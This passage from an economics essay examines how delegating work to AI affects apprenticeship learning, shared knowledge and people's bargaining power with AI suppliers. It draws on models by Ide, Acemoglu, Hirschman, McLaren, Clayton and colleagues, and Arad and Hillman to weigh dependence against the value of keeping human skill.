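where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when outstanding experts are less rare. Automating entry-level work reduces n. In Ide's numerical illustration, n falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5, so growth falls from 30 percent a period to about 10 percent. Output is 68 percent higher at first, but after three periods it is no higher than it would have been without the new automation, and from then on it falls further and further behind. If a period is ten years, as the illustration's discount rate of about 4 percent a year suggests, catching up takes three decades. The discounted total of all output is about 17 percent lower, even before counting the cost of the machines.

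The permanent slowdown depends on Ide's strong assumption that skill has no upper limit and that a few people are always far better than the rest, so there is always more to pass on. In the profession with six experts, by contrast, everyone eventually reaches 100, and AI only delays this by a generation. If the best practice in a field is already nearly as good as it can be, automation would slow its spread only for a while.

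Novices would often pay to keep their places if they could. Suppose the best expert would gain $20,000 a year more from using AI than from taking on an unpaid novice, and a year with this expert would add $50,000 to the novice's later earnings. Both would gain if the novice paid $30,000 for the place. But novices in the model have no savings, and they cannot borrow against what they will learn, because a lender can neither verify tacit knowledge nor repossess it. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. The expert therefore chooses AI, even though this leaves the expert and novice together $30,000 worse off than if the novice had stayed.

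This is why some novices in the model would work for the best experts without pay, but there still aren't enough places for all of them. Ide sees something similar at the consulting firms McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, which accept at most 1 percent of applicants, but grants that firms also turn people away to select the most able.

Apprentices can also leave as soon as they are trained. In a 2025 model by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, which Ide summarizes, experts deal with this by teaching slowly, so that the apprentice always has a reason to stay. AI takes over simple work that the apprentice would have done in return for training, so the expert gains less from taking one on. But if AI makes full expertise more valuable, apprentices have more reason to stay until they have learned everything. Apprenticeships could survive where this added incentive to stay is strong enough.

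Ide suggests possible remedies, including taxes or limits on some tools that automate entry-level work, subsidies for junior jobs with good mentors, and public support for training like medical residencies. A subsidy comes closest to supplying the payment that novices can't make. Ide shows that automating chores that teach nothing doesn't harm learning, but a tax could discourage firms from automating those too.

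### When technology spreads expertise

AI can also speed up learning if it frees the best experts to take on more novices. Suppose AI reduces the number of novices on each project from three to two but lets an expert run two projects instead of one. The expert then trains four novices instead of three. Ide finds that this can happen if AI is much more productive than novices and saves experts enough supervision. It doesn't happen if AI is only slightly better than a novice, or if supervising the remaining novices takes up most of an expert's time. Better AI makes the first obstacle less likely, but experts can still supervise only a limited number of novices.

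New technology can also create work for novices. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic, but junior analysts then had to clean up data and check complicated formulas. In Ide's model, such new tasks raise growth as long as they are productive enough for every working expert to adopt them, because the best experts then hire more novices.

Ide thinks generative AI has so far mostly displaced novices, and cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted it cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment held steady. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think it is too early to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring. Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. They point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are also those where many people began working from home.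 Remote work could also deprive novices of mentors. Ide cites research at a large company where younger engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues.

Counting junior jobs can't settle the question, because in Ide's model growth can slow even when every novice has a job. Researchers would need to track where novices work and with whom, and Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that AI moves them to worse mentors. There is evidence, though, that first jobs matter. Economists who finished their training when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions, and this affected their research output for years.

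Young people can respond to automation by choosing different careers. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, used data from LinkedIn profiles to model how early jobs prepare people for later ones. When people can choose a different first occupation, automation has less effect on relative wages, and workers with different skills share the gains more evenly. But automating one occupation can also lead employers to automate more of the jobs further up the same career ladder. One reason could be that if fewer people start as financial analysts, fewer will later be qualified to be financial managers, which would make managers more expensive and give employers more reason to automate their work. Changing careers may protect a young person's wages without replacing the experts that the old career would have produced.

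### Knowledge that nobody is paid to add

Novices in Ide's model would pay for more of their training if they could borrow. Public knowledge is harder to fund because people can use it whether or not they helped produce it.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge that go into a decision. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case. In their model, a person's effort produces both. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault to repair her own system also learns something that could help others with the same fault. Each person's contribution to the community's general knowledge is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

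AI then gives everyone good context-specific advice. People make less effort and still decide better, just as advocates of delegation promise. But they also add less to the shared stock, which keeps going out of date because the world changes. Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community knows the current state of the world. Let E be what people's efforts add to it and d how much the world changes before the next period. The next period's stock, X′, is given by

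1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + d.

If d is 0.1, a knowledge stock of 4 stays constant if people add about 2.67 each period. If AI advice halves what they add, the stock falls to about 3.5. People then put in even less effort, because knowing the details of a case is less useful to someone who knows less about such cases in general.

General knowledge eventually vanishes, however much there was at the start, if AI advice is accurate enough and people's effort is very responsive to its reward. The elasticity of effort must be above 4, meaning that a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4 percent. When little general knowledge is left, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter and lowers the reward for effort by about 30 percent. With an elasticity of 4, people also cut their effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain what remains, but with an elasticity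 of 6 they cut it to an eighth, and general knowledge keeps shrinking.

If effort is this responsive but AI is less accurate than the threshold, the outcome depends on how much general knowledge the community starts with. A community that starts with enough keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount needed to avoid collapse. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge still shrinks as AI gets more accurate, but it doesn't collapse suddenly.

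An elasticity of 4 is high. Most estimates of how much individuals change their working hours in response to pay are below 1, though people may more readily adjust the effort they put into learning. A gradual decline therefore seems more likely than the collapse in the paper's title.

Welfare can first rise and then fall as AI becomes more accurate. Making poor advice fairly good improves many more decisions than making very good advice nearly perfect, because very good advice already leads to the right decision most of the time. Each improvement also reduces human effort, and each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as less of it remains. When effort is elastic enough for knowledge to collapse, the best level of accuracy is below the collapse threshold, but not necessarily far below. Acemoglu and colleagues find that as the community that shares knowledge becomes very large,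 the ratio of the best level to the threshold approaches a limit, which works out at more than 80 percent. A regulator who aimed for the best level would therefore have little room for error.

They consider making AI advice deliberately less precise so that people keep learning, but this would be hard to justify to a patient who needs the best available diagnosis today. They also find that anything that helps people share what they have learned raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely. That finding is easier to act on. A company could, for example, pay its programmers to publish the faults they fix.

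One person cannot solve the problem by refusing to use AI. They would make worse decisions, or work harder to make equally good ones, and the stock of shared knowledge would hardly change.

Acemoglu and colleagues say that AI is already reducing shared knowledge. They cite a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and on Wikipedia pages about subjects that ChatGPT handles well. But less activity needn't mean less knowledge. The public has lost very little if people have stopped asking questions that somebody had already answered, but more if they have stopped posting solutions to new problems.

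### Grandmothers and machines

Everyone in this model is alike, lives for one period and learns only for personal benefit. Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that human societies also contain older people who pass on what they know because they care about those who depend on them. Robbins notes that in every human population anthropologists have studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. AI advice doesn't weaken older people's reason to teach, which was never to improve their own decisions. If even a few people keep adding to general knowledge for such reasons, the stock of it can't fall to zero.

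The formula supports this, and even a small group could make a large difference. In the example with a stock of 4, suppose that everyone else stops learning and older experts keep adding a tenth of what people used to add. The stock then settles at about 1.5, or 38 percent of its former level. Universities and professional bodies do a similar job by paying people to produce and teach general knowledge.

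A grandmother has her knowledge because she once did the work herself. If today's novices learn less, fewer of them will have decades of good judgment to draw on when they are old. Robbins wants senior practitioners to audit AI output and use the errors they find to improve standards and training data. That would make good use of today's experts, but somebody would still have to train the next ones.

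AI could also supply general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude this from their main model, although they mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI generates data without human effort, some general knowledge always survives, but they find that the same problems remain unless such data can fully replace what people learn. In the example, if AI added the full 2.67 each period, the stock would stay at 4 even if people stopped learning altogether.

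AI can probably do this more easily in some fields than in others. A system can test a program or check a mathematical proof on its own, but it can learn that a new drug makes elderly patients dizzy only if somebody notices the dizziness and reports it. In the model, people also need general knowledge themselves, because they must combine it with the AI's advice about their own case. But a patient doesn't need to understand a disease if an AI system understands both the disease and the patient. People could then know much less and still receive good treatment, as long as the system was reliable or somebody could still check it.

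An AI company might have good reason to collect the kind of knowledge that programmers used to post on Stack Overflow, because it could learn from the bugs that millions of users bring to it and charge for the answers. The company would then be paid for producing general knowledge, but it could keep that knowledge private, and programmers who stopped subscribing would have no public copy to use.

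## Trade dependence and bargaining power

A programmer who can no longer work without an AI subscription may have to pay more for it next year. The theorem guarantees a gain only to a party that can decline to trade, so the fifth premise of the argument for delegation was that supply continues on acceptable terms. An accident can interrupt supply, but a supplier can also exploit a buyer's dependence to demand more. Most research on this is about countries, but the same reasoning applies to people and firms.

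### Germany and its smaller neighbours

Economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes two ways in which trade makes a country powerful. Through the supply effect, a country that imports oil, metals or grain in exchange for things it needs less becomes better equipped for war. Through the influence effect, other countries come to rely on trading with it and will make concessions to avoid losing that trade.

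Hirschman accepted that both sides gain from trade. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, he argued that one side can gain much more than the other and therefore has more to lose if the trade stops. The loss also depends on how long and painful the adjustment would be, and on how much influence the groups that live off the trade have at home.

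Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s. By his figures, Germany bought 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports in 1938, but these made up only about 1.5 percent of Germany's imports. Bulgarian growers had developed their tobacco for German buyers and could not easily sell it elsewhere, so losing the trade would have seriously harmed Bulgaria but not Germany. Hirschman thought this kind of dependence could arise without anyone planning it. Germany first turned to south-eastern Europe because both it and its trading partners there were in debt and had weak currencies.

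Historians disagree about how much Germany gained. Ritschl (2003), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used secret records of Germany's foreign exchange balances from 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone did little to exploit the smaller countries. Germany paid more than world prices for many of their goods. Such prices make more sense for a government that wants its partners to fear losing the trade than for one trying to exploit them.

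### Dividing a larger output

Suppose a person and an AI supplier can produce 100 together in a year. Alone, the person could produce 60 and the supplier nothing. Working together adds 40, and if they split the gain evenly, the person gets 80 and the supplier gets 20.

Now suppose she specializes fully and stops practicing the tasks she delegates. Together they produce 120, but alone she could produce only 20. Working together now adds 100, and splitting that gain evenly gives her 20 plus 50, or 70. Output has risen by a fifth, but she is worse off than before because the supplier's share has risen from 20 to 50.

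The theorem still holds, since she gets more than the 20 she could now produce alone, and more than the 60 she could once have produced alone. But she gets 10 less than she would have if she had used AI and kept her skills.

Let T be what they produce together and d be her outside option, meaning what she could get without this supplier. With an even split, she gets

(T + d)/2.

Specializing therefore leaves her better off only if it raises T by more than it lowers d. In the example, T rises by 20 and d falls by 40. She could still gain by negotiating better, but she would need to win more than two-thirds of what working together adds.

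The loss may not show up at first. If the supplier still charges 20 after she specializes, she keeps 100. But if the trade ended now, she would lose 80 and the supplier only 20, the kind of imbalance Hirschman described. The supplier can use this imbalance to raise the price to 50, where each would lose 50 if the trade ended.

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) argues, against Hirschman, that such an imbalance doesn't by itself give the stronger side political influence. The supplier might also want the person's customer records, which are worth 3 to the supplier but 5 to her. If it is already charging as much as it can, it would have to cut its price by at least 5 to get them, so it would lose by the trade. If the records were worth more to the supplier than to her, she would sell them whichever side was more dependent. On this view, Germany gained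 influence by paying for it, though Hirschman denied that it had to pay high prices. Even if the objection is right, the person in the example still loses 10, whether in money or in favours.

A contract could prevent the loss. If, before she specialized, the supplier promised never to charge more than 30, she would get 90 and the supplier 30, and both would be better off than before. The promise would have to last as long as she would need to relearn the work, and a monthly subscription doesn't offer that. Clayton and colleagues argue similarly that powerful countries can gain by credibly limiting their own demands, because other countries then have less reason to make themselves independent.

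She could also protect herself by finding another supplier. In the table, she has specialized in every row but the first.

| Her alternative to the supplier | Joint output | Her outside option | She gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own skill, before specializing | 100 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| What is left of her skill | 120 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| A weaker AI model that she can run herself | 120 | 90 | 105 | 15 |
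| An identical rival supplier | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

In the last row, the two suppliers would undercut each other until neither earned anything, so she keeps the whole output. Real suppliers have costs, which she would have to cover. Someone with hardly any unaided skill can therefore do better than someone who has kept her skill, provided that suppliers compete.

Switching usually takes work, because she may have to move her files, rewrite her instructions and learn how the rival's system works. But in this example, switching to an identical rival would have to cost her more than 80 to leave her worse off than in the first row. A bigger danger is that the rival isn't independent of her current supplier. If both raise prices together, or one government can order both to stop serving her, her outside option falls back to 20.

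### Judge Bowker's objection

In 1988, Canadians were arguing about a free trade agreement with the United States that either government could cancel on six months' notice. Marjorie Bowker, a retired judge who campaigned against the agreement, warned that Canadian firms would rebuild their factories and retrain their workers to serve American customers, and that the United States could then win concessions by threatening to cancel.

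McLaren (1997), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, built a model in which the judge's objection is correct. A very small country trades with a large one, and its workers must permanently choose an industry before the two governments settle the terms of trade. If the workers expect a deal, they all go into the export industry. The country would then do very badly without an agreement, so its government has to give up much of the gain from trade to get one.

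Formulas in an earlier working-paper version (McLaren 1994) show how large the loss can be. Suppose people spend half their income on each of two goods and opportunity costs differ between the countries by a factor of four, as they did between the person and the AI in the example of analyses and meetings. If each worker in the small country can consume 2 units without trade, free trade at the large country's prices would raise this to 4. But the concessions the small country must make to get free trade reduce each worker's consumption to 1 unit, half of what it would have been with no trade. The small country gains from a negotiated deal only if opportunity costs differ by a factor of more than 16.

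If the goods are poorer substitutes than this, the large country takes everything. If they are better substitutes, a smaller difference in opportunity costs is enough for the small country to gain. When the small country would lose from a deal, it would be better off if its workers expected a trade war, because some of them would then stay out of the export industry.

These results depend on the assumptions that workers cannot change industry and that there is only one trading partner. McLaren thinks more partners would probably help, though he calls this speculation. He also criticizes Hirschman for overlooking the importance of sunk costs, or unrecoverable investments. If Bulgaria could have replanted its tobacco fields overnight with a crop France wanted, Germany would have had little power over it.

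A person bargaining alone can foresee the danger and hold back. The workers in the model foresee it too, but each has a negligible effect on the country's bargaining power, so none has a reason to hold back. Something similar could happen with AI, because AI companies usually post one price for everyone.

Suppose a single company with no costs sells an AI and has 100 potential customers. People who have kept their skills produce 100 a year with the AI and 60 without it, so it is worth 40 to them. People who have specialized produce 120 with it and 20 without it, so it is worth 100 to them. While fewer than 40 people have specialized, the company earns most by charging everyone 40. Specialists then keep 80 and the others keep 60, so specializing looks attractive. Once more than 40 have specialized, the company earns more by charging 100 and losing the other customers. Specialists then keep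 only 20, while people who kept their skills still have 60. No single specialist could have prevented the price rise by choosing not to specialize.

### Chokepoints and near-total control

Some suppliers are powerful because everyone else uses them too. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how businesses that want cheap and easy connections gradually route their money and messages through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use that authority, can exploit it in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where one person can watch everyone else), and it can cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect").

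Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. The United States and its allies have been able to get information from SWIFT and to exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could also collect information, but it lacked the institutions to make companies cut other countries off.

AI companies can also become hubs of information, since users send them contracts, computer code, medical questions and plans. A government with authority over a company could demand to see what foreign users have sent. But AI only partly fits Farrell and Newman's account, which exempts markets that have many suppliers and need no shared network. A bank must use the same messaging system as other banks, whereas an architect can use a different AI system from her clients, and a programmer can sometimes switch systems by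 changing a few lines of code. But only a handful of companies sell the most capable systems, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips.

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model the limits of such power. The target of a threat complies only if it would lose less by complying than by being punished, a limit that economists call the participation constraint. The specialist in the bargaining example would refuse to give up more than 100 of the 120, because she could produce 20 alone. A powerful country can demand more if it threatens to cut off several things at once, such as dollar payments and semiconductors. A company that sells AI, data storage and office software to the same customer could likewise demand more by making all three depend on one contract.

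Power grows fastest as control becomes nearly complete. According to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, a country that controls 95 percent of an input can dictate terms, while one that controls 85 percent has much less power because its targets have a workable alternative. The same three economists offer a simpler model in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (2025). If a country loses access to a share Ω of what its producers buy, the fraction of its output that remains is

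(1 − Ω)^(β/(σ − 1)).

Here σ measures how easily other inputs can replace the lost ones, and β, which is below 1, measures how much output rises when producers use more of every input. The table shows how much output the country loses when β is 0.9.

| Share of purchases cut off | Loss with good substitutes (σ = 4) | Loss with poor substitutes (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 71% |
| 60% | 24% | 81% |
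| 85% | 43% | 97% |
| 95% | 59% | Over 99% |

When substitutes are good, raising a country's share of supply from 85 to 95 percent adds 16 percentage points to the loss it can cause, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent adds 5. When substitutes are poor, a country that controls 85 percent can already do almost as much damage as one that controls 95 percent. A small alternative supplier is therefore valuable only if its product can do most of the same work. The model also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more without raising their prices, which may not be true in an emergency.

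Russia's experience suggests that even a modest alternative can help. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues believe this helps explain why the much broader sanctions that followed its 2022 invasion of Ukraine had somewhat limited effects.

### Open-weight models and export controls

For AI users, the most important alternative may be an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't later withdraw a downloaded copy or raise its price, and doesn't see what people do with it. Such a model can help even people who never use it. In the bargaining example, the specialist stayed with her usual supplier but got 105 instead of 70 because she could have run a weaker model herself.

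The protection has limits. Running a large model takes expensive chips, so many users would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could also raise its prices or refuse to serve those users. A downloaded model goes out of date. Suppose the supplier's AI improves until she and the supplier can produce 200 together, while she can still produce only 90 with the open model. She would get 145, more than before, but the supplier's share would rise from 15 to 55. To keep her bargaining power, she needs somebody to keep publishing good new models.

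Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, so the Chinese government has some control over this alternative. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban some exports and require permission for others. The banned items would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party.

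The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through an API. Foreign customers could therefore keep sending requests to a restricted model in China even if they could not get a copy to run at home. They would be more dependent than if they ran their own copy, because the operator can see their requests and stop answering them.

But AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the draft came while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety. The draft wouldn't take away models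 people have already downloaded, but it shows that the supply of new ones depends partly on one government's policy.

The United States has used similar powers to restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded by doing more research and development at home. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, expects such responses and warns that export controls could leave the United States facing a more advanced rival. A supplier that uses its power too freely may therefore lose it, although its customers can struggle for years before they have an alternative.

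### When employers and governments need people less

People can also lose bargaining power without depending on any AI supplier. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and run the administration. If AI can do these things, workers gain less by threatening to strike, and officials gain less by refusing orders. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and governments choose whatever works better or costs less.

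Suppose that an employee and her firm produce 100 together, that she could earn 60 elsewhere and that the firm would produce nothing without her. An even split of the gain gives her 80. The firm then buys an AI system that could produce 30 without her. Working together now adds only 10 to what they could get separately, so she gets 65. If f is what the firm could produce without her, her share is

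(T + d − f)/2.

An AI user who becomes dependent on one supplier has a lower d. The employee may never have used AI, and her d is still 60, but f has risen from 0 to 30. Keeping up her skills or finding a cheaper AI supplier might raise d, but neither would lower f, so the two problems need different remedies. Competition among AI suppliers can even weaken her position by making her cheaper to replace. Refusing to use AI would not protect her, just as it would not have restored the translator's old rates.

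### Other protections and the cost of alternatives

People have protections other than being hard to replace. A regulator could stop the supplier in the first example from charging more than 30, which would leave the specialist with 90. She could also own part of the supplier. A one-fifth stake would give her 10 of its 50, bringing her income back to 80, where it was before she specialized. The steep fall in the cost of using AI suggests that competition has also worked well so far at keeping prices down.

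A person's vote also does not depend on being productive. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in many democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Norway is still a democracy, although decades of large oil income have made its government less dependent on taxing people's work.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that such protections can weaken together. Companies that earn most of a country's income can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and a government that gets its revenue from them has less reason to listen to anyone else. Pensioners live in countries that still need workers, many of whom expect to be pensioners one day, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so neither example shows what would happen in a country that needed hardly anyone's work. People may find it easier to win legal rights and a share in ownership while governments and firms still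 need them.

Trying to avoid all dependence would also be costly. Clayton and colleagues point out that when one country leaves a payment system or shared technology, the system becomes less useful to those who remain, so others may leave too. Everyone can end up poorer, including the dominant country. They also think that most industries give nobody much power, either because no country controls enough of the supply or because buyers can easily find substitutes. They recommend finding the few chokepoints, building alternatives there, and continuing to trade in everything else.

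The same advice applies to a person. In the first example, she does best by maximizing T + d, whereas maximizing T alone gives the highest total output. Keeping all her skills protects her share but reduces output by 20. If she could practise just enough to produce 50 alone and 115 with the supplier, she would get 82.5, more than if she had kept all her skills or none. She may need less practice than that if she can find another supplier. Keeping her files in a format that other AI systems can read might protect her just as well.

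## The national security exception and the case for keeping capacity

Practising a task that AI does more cheaply can strengthen a person's bargaining position and insure them against losing AI altogether. Governments have long reasoned this way about trade. Even economists who favour free trade usually accept that a country may keep up an industry it would need in a war, though imports would be cheaper in peacetime.

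Adam Smith argued for a national security exception to free trade in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the same chapter where he mocked making wine from Scottish hothouse grapes at thirty times the cost of importing it. He thought Britain's defence depended largely on how many sailors and ships it had. The Navigation Acts, a series of laws dating from 1651, limited Britain's coastal and colonial trade to ships with British owners and crews that were at least three-quarters British. They also took business from the Dutch, who carried much of Europe's cargo. Smith admitted that the laws made Britain poorer, because with fewer foreign ships in its ports it paid more for imports and got less for exports. But he considered defence "of much more importance than opulence", and called the legislation perhaps the wisest of England's commercial regulations.

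The Acts preserved a skill as well as an industry. Sailors take years to train, and men who had learned the work on merchant ships could serve in the navy when war came.

### The exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty on which the WTO's rules for goods are based, contains a similar exception. Article XXI, reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, as long as the action relates to nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". During the drafting in 1947, the American delegate warned that if the exception were too broad, countries would adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

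No tribunal interpreted Article XXI until 2019, when a WTO panel ruled on a complaint by Ukraine. Russia had required road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to go through Belarus, and banned some of it. Russia argued that only Russia could judge what its security needed. The United States agreed, arguing that the panel had no standard by which to judge.

The panel disagreed with both. Whether there is a war or an emergency is a question of fact, and ordinary political or economic quarrels don't count. A government may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and can't relabel a trade interest as a security one. Its measures must also have a plausible connection to the emergency, and the further the situation is from armed conflict, the more the government has to explain. Russia still won because the UN General Assembly had already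 recognized that its dispute with Ukraine involved armed conflict. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, welcome the panel's power to review abuse but think the panel should have examined the economics of the restrictions more strictly.

Article XXI binds governments, so it doesn't apply to a hospital deciding how its staff should use AI. But anyone who claims that a skill is too important to delegate should be able to answer the panel's questions by saying which emergency they have in mind and how the skill would help.

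### How much practice to keep

Smith didn't say how much of an industry a country should keep. Arad and Hillman (1979) worked out a rule in *Embargo threat, learning and departure from comparative advantage*, using the example of whether Israel should build its next warplane or rely on imports. (Israel later developed a fighter, the Lavi, but cancelled it in 1987, largely because of the cost.) In their model, a country can import a good freely today but may face an embargo later. Making some at home now costs more than importing it, but the practice makes home production cheaper if the embargo comes.

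Let c be the cost of making a unit at home today, p the price of importing one, π the probability of an embargo and Q the amount the country would have to make during it. If the country makes q units today, each unit will cost k(q) to make in an embargo, and k falls as q rises. The extra cost today plus the expected cost of supplying itself later is

q(c − p) + πQ·k(q).

Making one more unit today adds c − p to this total. If it also reduces the later cost of each unit by b, it takes away πQb. Since each extra unit teaches less than the one before, the country should go on producing until

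c − p = πQb.

The country should produce until today's loss on the last unit equals the probability of an embargo times what the practice gained from making that unit would save during one. Arad and Hillman also account for how much an extra dollar matters today and during an embargo. If it matters more during an embargo, the country should produce somewhat more than this formula implies.

The rule also applies to skills. Suppose an hour of practice costs a person $10, because AI could have done the work more cheaply, and she has a 5 percent chance of losing access to AI next year. If she loses access, the first hour of practice will have saved her $300 and the second $160. The first hour is worth 5 percent of $300, or $15, and the second is worth $8, so she should practise for one hour and let AI do the rest.

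| Chance of losing access | Value of the first hour | Value of the second hour | Hours worth practising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 | $3.20 | None |
| 5% | $15 | $8 | One |
| 10% | $30 | $16 | At least two |

She needs only a rough estimate of the risk, because one hour is the right amount for any probability between 3.3 and 6.25 percent. The savings may be harder to estimate, particularly for a kind of failure that has never happened.

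Unlike the infant-industry argument, this one doesn't require the learner to catch up. Arad and Hillman assume that the country will remain the more expensive producer however much it practises. If no embargo comes, the country goes back to importing everything and has nothing to show for the expense, like a homeowner whose insured house didn't burn down. For the same reason, the price of imports in a future without an embargo doesn't affect how much the country should produce today. People can therefore have good reason to practise even if they expect AI to be far better and cheaper next year, provided the chance of losing access to it is the same. Cheaper AI today does weaken the case for practising, because people give up more by doing the work themselves.

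Other backups weaken the argument much more. Suppose the person has a second AI system that works in nine out of ten cases where the first one fails. Her chance of having no AI is then 0.5 percent, and the first hour of practice is worth $1.50, so she shouldn't practise at all. The argument therefore supports keeping human skill mainly against failures that would disable every available AI system, such as a long power cut or an attack on the network.

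Arad and Hillman don't expect private firms to keep capacity without help. As in Redding's model, a firm's competitors learn as much from its production as it does, so even an embargo would bring it no profit to offset the loss from producing today. Similarly, a hospital whose staff can work without AI protects patients whom other hospitals turn away during an outage, but it has little reason to consider those patients when it sets its training budget.

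A country may have another reason to produce at home if its dependence makes an embargo more likely, as it could when a foreign government wants leverage. Suppose the figures above are a country's, in millions of dollars, and the second round of practice also cuts the chance of an embargo from 5 to 4.8 percent. If an embargo would cost $2 billion without that round, the round is worth about $11.7 million instead of $8 million, which is more than it costs. A single customer's practice is unlikely to affect whether a supplier cuts them off, and nobody's practice makes a power cut less likely.

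### Subsidies, tariffs and stockpiles

In Arad and Hillman's model, the government pays home producers the difference between their cost and the import price, and decides how much to buy from them. A tariff could also make home production profitable, but it would raise the price of everything the country still imported.

Suppose a consultant needs 100 analyses, which cost her $20 each to write or $10 each to buy from AI, and the government wants her to write 10 of them. It could pay her $10 for each of those 10, or it could tax every AI analysis by $10 so that AI is no longer cheaper. Either way, those 10 analyses use $100 more in resources than AI would have needed. But if 30 of the other 90 are worth only $14 each to her, she will do without them under the tax, which wastes another $4 on each, or $120 in total. The subsidy is better unless raising the money for it does as much harm, a problem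 that Arad and Hillman assume away.

A subsidy can still fail if it pays for the wrong thing. In *Of Bounties*, another chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith accepted that a country might tax its other industries to support one it needed for defence, and thought this might justify Britain's payments to exporters of sailcloth and gunpowder. He was much more sceptical of the payments to herring boats, which people defended as a cheap way to keep up a supply of sailors. The government paid by the size of the boat, regardless of its catch, and Smith feared that too many owners went to sea to catch "not the fish, but the bounty". In 1759 the Scottish boats that qualified brought back four barrels in total. The bounties came to about £159 for each barrel fit for sale, when the usual price was about a guinea. Smith added that the scheme had ruined the small-boat fishery, which people said had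 once employed as many seamen.

An employer who pays staff for hours logged without AI could make the same mistake. Smith preferred prizes for people who excelled at their trade, because they encouraged skill directly and were too small to draw many people into the wrong occupation.

Stockpiling is often the simplest protection for goods that keep, such as oil. Arad and Hillman leave it out of their model, partly because weapons go out of date. Skill is even harder to store, since documents preserve only what somebody knew and thought to write down. In the 2000s the United States tried to make more Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and almost all the workers who had made it were gone. After long delays, engineers discovered that the process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients,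 which modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even excellent records might have left it out.

A downloaded AI model is a better stockpile than a manual in one respect, because it can both describe the work and do it. But it is useless without power and a computer that can run it.

Another possibility is to keep a small reserve of experts, as militaries do. American reservists traditionally train one weekend a month and two weeks a year, because people who never train soon stop being useful. A reserve has to be larger if everyone might need it at once. Suppose that each of 100 clinics has a 5 percent chance of losing its AI in a given year. If the failures are independent, a reserve that can cover ten clinics will be enough in about 99 years out of 100. If all the clinics depend on the same supplier and lose it together, that reserve can cover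 only a tenth of them.

### Navigators and pilots

In the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It began teaching the subject again in 2015 because the Navy was concerned that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. A sextant can't be jammed, and a good navigator can use one to find a ship's position to within a mile or two. That is much less precise than GPS, which is accurate to a few metres, but far better than having no position in the middle of an ocean.

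The Navy still steers by satellite every day, and the new lessons were much shorter than the old course. This is roughly what Arad and Hillman's rule recommends if the first few hours of practice provide most of the protection. It isn't clear that they do, since an officer who had a few lessons at the academy and never used a sextant again might not remember enough to help.

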